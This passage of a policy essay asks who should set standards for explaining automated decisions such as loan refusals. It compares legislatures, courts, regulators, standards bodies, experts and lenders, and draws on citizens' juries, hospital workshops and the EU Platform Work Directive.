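Agreement among so many participants takes time, and by October 2025 the work was far behind schedule. That month, CEN and CENELEC decided that a small group of experts already active on the committee should finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the end of 2026 as the target. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. Their worry is reasonable, because a private committee is not elected and its authority rests mostly on broad agreement.

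When a legislature leaves the details to a committee, the committee's delays can also delay the law. The regulation that postponed the Act's high-risk rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) cites late standards and late national arrangements for supervision among the reasons why compliance had become harder than expected.

### Experts and researchers

An independent expert can understand a model and has no stake in selling loans. Courts already rely on such experts, as the Vienna court did in CK's case. Its expert knew what it would take to reconstruct the score, but that is different from knowing what most customers could understand.

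Shanklin and colleagues show how far experts can go before they need help from someone with authority. They can recommend a reference applicant close to the cut-off, because the form of the notice, the official commentary and the aim of educating applicants all support that choice. But they offer no rule on whether to divide joint effects between factors, where the considerations conflict.

That restraint seems right. More research could show how often a divided effect hides an easy correction, but not how much that should count against the method.

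Researchers also disagree about technical matters. Shanklin and colleagues quote one assessment that some measures of faithfulness "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". If each court appointed its own expert, similar applicants could get different kinds of explanation. A losing party can challenge an expert's report in court, but nobody can appeal a published method that lenders have adopted. Researchers are not always independent either, since some work for banks.

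### Deployers

The lender knows its data, model and cut-off better than any outsider, and it can revise its explanations the day it changes its model. It also has some reason to explain well, since it loses good customers when errors go uncorrected. European law already depends on this knowledge. Loredan points out that Article 25 of the GDPR obliges controllers to build data protection into their systems, and argues that controllers should build in explanations from the start.

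If the lender set the standard, it would be writing the rules for evidence against itself. Wells Fargo's procedure for choosing reasons lets the company that uses it choose the reference applicant. The bank's researchers discuss several options, including the point on the approval boundary closest to the refused person, but their own example uses a profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Nothing suggests that they chose it to hide anything, but in the loan illustration, changing only the reference applicant replaced both reasons in a two-reason notice.

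A lender could therefore choose the reference that produces the least awkward reasons, while following its procedure perfectly and stating nothing false. Another lender could choose a different reference, so two people with identical files would receive different reasons. If the patent office grants the bank's application and a regulator later makes the method compulsory, competitors might need the bank's permission to comply with the law.

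### The candidates compared

| | Knowledge of the system | Knowledge of recipients' needs | Gain from a weak standard | Accountability | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Low | General, from voters and lobbyists | Little directly, but lobbyists may gain | To voters | High if the rule is detailed |
| Courts | Whatever the parties and experts supply | Good for the person who sues | None | Appeals and published reasons | Low at first, better after appeals |
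| Regulator | Fairly good, across many firms | Good if it studies complaints | Little, but a new government can change its aims | To government, legislature and courts | High while the guidance lasts |
| Standards body | Good | Depends on who attends | Some members may gain | Weak, apart from the Commission's review | High |
| Experts and researchers | Good with access to the model | Limited, since few test explanations on people | Depends on who pays them | Mostly to other researchers | Low |
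| Deployer | Best | Mixed, since it meets customers but may not ask them | High | To regulators and courts, if someone complains | Only within the firm |

Adding up these entries to find a winner would require weighting the five criteria, which is another value judgement. The pattern is more useful than a total because it shows that deployers, who know the most about models, also have the most to gain from a weak standard, while legislators, who answer to the most people, know the least about models.

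A body's lack of knowledge is easier to repair than its lack of accountability. A regulator can order a lender to hand over its model, and a legislature can call experts to give evidence. But a bank that consults its customers about its refusal letters can still ignore them, and they can't vote it out. This favours giving the value judgement to an accountable body and requiring the knowledgeable ones to inform it.

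### Dividing the task

Several bodies could share the work. The legislature could define the purpose of explanations, a regulator could turn that purpose into a test, and courts or data protection authorities could decide individual cases. Lenders would still choose the method, and standards bodies and researchers would advise on the test.

Suppose a legislature ranks helping applicants find errors above helping them qualify next time. The regulator might then require a notice to name every fact whose correction alone would have changed the decision, and every group of facts that would have changed it only if they were corrected together. In the loan illustration, high utilisation and short history each meet this condition alone, and the missed payment and the inquiries meet it as a pair. A notice that gives only the missed payment and the inquiries would fail, whatever method the lender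 used to choose them. A court might still have to decide whether "high card utilisation" was clear enough for an applicant who thought it meant she used her card too often.

With dozens of features, there could be hundreds of such groups. The regulator would need another rule for which to list first, and could take it from the legislature's ranking. Facts that might be wrong would then come before facts that are merely easy to change.

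One objection is that this spreads responsibility too thin. If an applicant gets a useless letter, the lender could say it passed the test, the regulator could say it followed the statute, and the legislature could say it left the details to specialists. Europe's experience with AI standards supports the objection. Legislators relied on the committee's standards, but the committee fell behind. The Commission pressed it to hurry, some committee members protested at the haste, and the legislators then postponed the rules. Each had a reason for what it did, but the people the rules were meant to protect had to wait.

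The American case supports the same conclusion. Congress required lenders to give reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained how specific those reasons had to be, then withdrew its explanation. Lenders still choose how to select the reasons they give.

Two rules would limit the damage. First, the lender should remain liable for its letter, even one that passed an official test, if the applicant can show that it misled her. This gives the lender a reason to look beyond the test, though it also makes compliance less predictable. Second, if the regulator hasn't produced a test by a fixed date, the duty should apply anyway, because otherwise anyone who doesn't want to explain a decision would benefit from each delay. Courts would then judge letters directly against the statute's purpose. The Court of Justice had no official test in CK's case, and it still said what "meaningful"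 requires.

Whoever writes the test can change the purpose without drawing attention to it. If the legislature names two aims and doesn't rank them, the regulator has to choose between, for example, 30 corrected files and 120 loans, and its choice may look like a technical detail. The regulator should therefore publish how many loans it counted as equal to one corrected file. If it used three and legislators think the number should be ten, they could then overrule it.

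## How affected people can take part in setting it

A regulator that decides how many loans should count as equal in value to one corrected file could also ask people who have received refusal letters. The argument for involving them is that they know what they need from an explanation, a bad standard harms them, and a standard they had no part in making lacks legitimacy.

A refused applicant knows whether she wanted the letter to fix her file, plan another application or complain, while an engineer can only guess. But, like the applicant who misread "high card utilisation", she may not know which kind of letter would help her. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026), 13 of the 29 people questioned at a Geneva hospital had never come across the idea of AI transparency, though 25 rated it important. An organiser can therefore ask people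 about their aims straight away, but should ask about the content of letters only after they have tried some out.

Automated decisions do harm some of the people they affect. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of workers in Texas who find jobs through apps. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. But explanations cost money, and a lender may pass that cost on to borrowers who never needed an explanation. People who bear the consequences of a bad standard have a strong claim to be heard when it is set, but that doesn't entitle them to set it alone.

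Opponents can reply to the point about legitimacy that applicants already vote for the legislature, while nobody elects a panel of volunteers, and most refused applicants would have no more say than before. This is a good reason not to give a panel the final word. It is a weaker objection to a panel that advises, because legislatures leave words like "meaningful" open and unelected people often end up interpreting them.

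### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a small group of ordinary people who resemble the wider population, hear evidence on a policy question and reach conclusions together. In February 2019, juries met in Manchester and Coventry. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, commissioned them with a patient safety research centre. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, were then preparing guidance on explaining AI decisions.

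Each jury had 18 members. According to van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, the organisers chose them from 451 applicants to match the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match the range of opinions about automation in a national survey. Jurors received £500 for five days' work, which ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn* (2019) describes:

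1. On the first two days, one expert explained the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, another explained the law, a third argued for accuracy and a fourth for explanations.
2. On the next two days, jurors considered four imaginary uses of AI. They discussed three possible systems for each, and voted.
3. On the last day, they answered general questions, such as whether people and AI systems should give similar explanations.

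System A was right 75% of the time and gave a full explanation. System B was right 85% of the time and gave a partial explanation, which identified the important facts but didn't say how they mattered. System C was right 95% of the time and gave no explanation. The table shows how many of the 36 jurors chose each system and how many thought it at least fairly important for the person to get an explanation.

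| | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Job shortlisting | Selecting offenders for rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A (75%, full explanation) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| System B (85%, partial explanation) | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| System C (95%, no explanation) | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| Explanation at least fairly important | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |

Jurors thought that a stroke patient needs a fast, correct diagnosis, and that patients don't usually hear how doctors reached one. Jurors in Coventry compared a kidney match to a lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". They thought accuracy mattered less in hiring because there is no single best person for a job, and that rejected candidates could learn from feedback. Some doubted that software could judge whether an offender might reoffend, and wanted an explanation that the police and the offender could discuss.

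A rough calculation helps explain the pattern. In 1,000 decisions, System A makes 250 mistakes and System C makes 50. If nobody can correct System C's mistakes, System A leaves fewer uncorrected only when its explanations lead people to correct more than 200 of its 250. A rejected job candidate might have time to seek a correction, but a stroke patient may not, and someone shortlisted for a job by mistake won't ask for one.

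A loan refusal resembles a hiring decision more than a medical one, because the applicant can change some of the facts and has time to object. But the juries didn't consider loans. The organisers also didn't ask them what an explanation should contain or how it should look, so the votes don't help a regulator choose between a list of factors and a counterfactual.

The juries influenced *Explaining AI in practice*, guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute. It sets out good practice but isn't a statutory code, so British lenders don't have to follow its advice where it goes beyond the law.

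### Six workshops in a hospital

In co-design, participants help to shape the explanations themselves. Bjelogrlic and colleagues held six workshops of about an hour each at Geneva University Hospitals, and each workshop built on the one before:

1. Participants wrote down what they liked and disliked about AI and what they wanted to know about it, before anyone had briefed them.
2. They sorted possible requirements into essential, useful and accessory, without considering whether each was feasible.
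3. For five uses of AI, from a public chatbot to treatment advice, they rated the risk and the least transparency they would accept.
4. They repeated the ratings after a short briefing on what explanation methods can and can't do.
5. Lawyers answered their questions.
6. Small groups rated concrete proposals as satisfactory, in need of more work or unacceptable, and could suggest others.

The largest share of participants, 84%, called the ability to request human review essential, compared with 68% for an explanation of the factors that determined the decision. The minimum transparency participants would accept was about 6.5 out of 10 for the public chatbot and more than 7.7 for AI that influences treatment. The briefing made no detectable difference. In the last workshop, the groups accepted 79 of 151 proposals without changes and rejected two.

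Some opinions changed when participants moved from principles to details. Human review was their clear favourite when they could ignore feasibility, but they doubted that a proposed right to human contact would work in the riskiest uses.

The Geneva panel wanted more transparency as AI became more involved in care, whereas the British jurors were most willing to give up explanations in medicine. The most likely reason is that the jurors had to accept less accuracy in return for transparency, while the Geneva workshops involved no such trade-off. The groups also differed. Only six of the original 31 Geneva members were there as patients, carers or parents, and 11 were health professionals.

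Bjelogrlic and colleagues say that how much transparency is needed, of what kind and for whom, is an empirical question. Workshops can show what participants want, but they can't show whether the hospital ought to provide it.

A similar exercise about loans would need refused borrowers, not just legal experts like those whom State and colleagues interviewed.

### What the Platform Work Directive gives workers

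A union can keep negotiating with a company for years, whereas jurors serve for only a week. The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) gives unions and other representatives a role in how apps such as Uber and Deliveroo manage people. About 43 million people in the EU work through such platforms.

A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, whereas the GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions. The platform must provide a contact person with the authority to discuss the decision. If it suspends an account, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. The worker or her representative can request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

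Workers' representatives also have rights of their own:

- The platform must consult them before it introduces an automated system or substantially changes how it uses one.
- They can bring an expert of their choice where they need one. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay, if the cost is proportionate.
- They receive detailed information about the main factors in automated decisions and the relative importance of each.
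- They take part in an evaluation, at least every two years, of how automated decisions affect workers.

Member states may also use collective agreements to set more specific rules on explanations. This comes closest to letting affected people write the standard themselves. For example, a union and a delivery company could agree that every suspension notice must state how many customer ratings the system counted and over what period.

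Representatives can also spot patterns that one worker would miss. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised riders for missing work, even when they were ill or on strike. A single rider might have noticed only that she was getting fewer shifts.

Consultation lets representatives give their views but doesn't let them block a decision. Representatives of self-employed people have weaker rights. They can receive information and request reviews, but the directive doesn't entitle them to consultation or a paid expert. Where workers have no representatives, the platform only has to inform the workers of planned changes. How much say people have therefore depends heavily on whether they count as employees. The directive presumes that they do if the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

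Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli reported the day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so most platform workers in the EU can't yet use these rights against a platform.

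The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) quotes the Commission urging governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Court of Justice can fine countries that are late. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions also worry that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws. Under the directive's own terms, governments can't use it as a valid reason for reducing workers' protection.

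Workers have also tried to influence the national laws. In October, fourteen Greek delivery workers' unions sent their demands to a labour ministry committee (Simits 2026, *Delivery workers demand stronger protections as Greece prepares to adopt EU platform*). *A window of opportunity at risk* finds that the debate in Germany has narrowed to legal classification. Classification affects who gets consulted, but not what a suspension notice should say.

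### How organisers can distort the answer

The British jurors judged invented systems, with accuracy figures that made the choice clear but not realistic. Bjelogrlic and colleagues likewise recorded what people said they would accept rather than what they accepted in practice. Participants in such exercises may demand details they would never read. An organiser can reduce this problem by recruiting people who were recently refused and by using real letters. A regulator should still test the chosen letter on a larger group before making it compulsory.

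How the question is framed may matter as much as who takes part. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute acknowledge that some experts consider the trade-off between accuracy and explanation false. They also accept that their wording may have led jurors to think like the majority who get a correct decision, rather than the minority who don't. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey whose participants were similarly told that a more accurate AI is often less explainable.

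The choice of witnesses may have contributed to the difference between medicine and the other settings. Jurors heard from a kidney patient and a stroke support worker, but the witnesses on hiring and criminal justice were people who would use the systems rather than be subject to their decisions. An independent panel had reviewed all the materials for bias, so review alone isn't enough to prevent this imbalance. Organisers could also give half the jurors the same question from the viewpoint of someone wrongly refused, and see whether their votes differ.

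A study can also vary accuracy and explanation separately. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction* (2026), 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between hiring systems that differed in error rate, explanation, appeal and other features. If people want procedures such as explanation and appeal only to catch mistakes, they should value them more as wrongful rejections increase. The design can test this without telling participants that accuracy and explanation conflict.

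Even well-informed groups disagree. The Manchester jurors split equally between the three hiring systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose System B. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) asked laypeople to judge explanations in scenarios such as a retiree's refused loan, and its title argues against a single solution. A lender can offer more detail to those who want it, as some companies suggested to the ICO, but everyone still gets the same first page. An organiser should therefore report who disagreed and why, not just an average.

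A lender that picks its own panel could fill it with satisfied customers. The British organisers guarded against this by hiring a social enterprise to recruit the jurors and by having people who had not run the juries analyse the jurors' reasons. The directive relies on representatives whom workers choose and experts whom those representatives choose. Neither method is perfect, since 32 of the 36 jurors came through one job website and many workers have no union.

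### What a majority can't give away

Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a right to an explanation in all circumstances may conflict with citizens' preferences and best interests. This is a reasonable argument about which system a health service should buy, because a more explainable but less accurate one could misdiagnose more patients. It doesn't justify withholding an explanation when providing it wouldn't reduce accuracy. The fact that thirty-one jurors were content with an unexplained stroke diagnosis is also no reason for a hospital to refuse an explanation to a patient who wants one.

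None of the jurors knew whether they would be among the people misdiagnosed, which could be a reason to think they chose fairly. It would be a stronger reason if the question had made them think about those people.

The usual safeguard is a legal minimum that no vote can lower. Under the directive, for example, collective agreements may add more specific rules to protect workers but can't remove the right to an explanation.

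### A panel for the loan example

Suppose a regulator has to choose between the list of factors, the counterfactual about card utilisation and the table of weights. An independent organisation brings together 15 recently refused applicants, six lenders and two of the regulator's staff. The applicants first say what they wanted from their own refusal letters, and then try to predict lending decisions from each notice. The lenders explain the costs, and the regulator's staff explain what the law already requires.

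The prediction exercise soon exposes the misleading split of the joint points in the table of weights, and the regulator corrects it before anyone votes. The applicants then turn out to have three aims, with five people in each group:

| Main aim | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | List | Table | Counterfactual |
| Qualifying next time | Counterfactual | List | Table |
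| Disputing how the lender weighs facts | Table | Counterfactual | List |

The list beats the table by 10 votes to 5, the table beats the counterfactual by 10 to 5, and the counterfactual beats the list by 10 to 5. This is Condorcet's paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle. If the panel votes on two notices and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides which notice wins.

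If the six lenders also voted and all preferred the counterfactual, it would beat the table 11 to 10 and the list 16 to 5. The counterfactual is the notice that gives the applicant no reason to check her missed payment, so the lenders should give evidence but not vote.

Discussion can resolve this conflict. A letter could list all four factors and add that low card utilisation would have been enough, with the table available on request. The panel could then vote on what comes first and which words to use.

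With fifty features, the letter would not have room for both the list and the advice, so the panel would have to weigh finding errors against getting loans. Each member could say how many new loans one corrected file is worth. In the invented trial of two notices, the list was better if a corrected file was worth more than four new loans. If eight of the 15 applicants gave a number above four, the regulator would have a reason to choose the list, and it should explain publicly if it chose the advice anyway.

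The lender has to run the model to find out whether the missed payment added 3 points, because a vote can't establish that. A vote also can't show that other applicants will understand "card utilisation", since the members have had far more help than someone who opens the letter at home. Whether a lender may count an applicant's district is a legal question.

The panel also shouldn't decide whether a letter may omit the applicant's district. Suppose Lender B's model adds points for the districts where two of the 15 applicants live. The other 13 might vote for a shorter letter that omits this factor, and the two wouldn't learn the fact they have most reason to contest. Before the panel meets, the regulator should require letters to include every main reason, and it should tell members at the start that they can't vote on this requirement.
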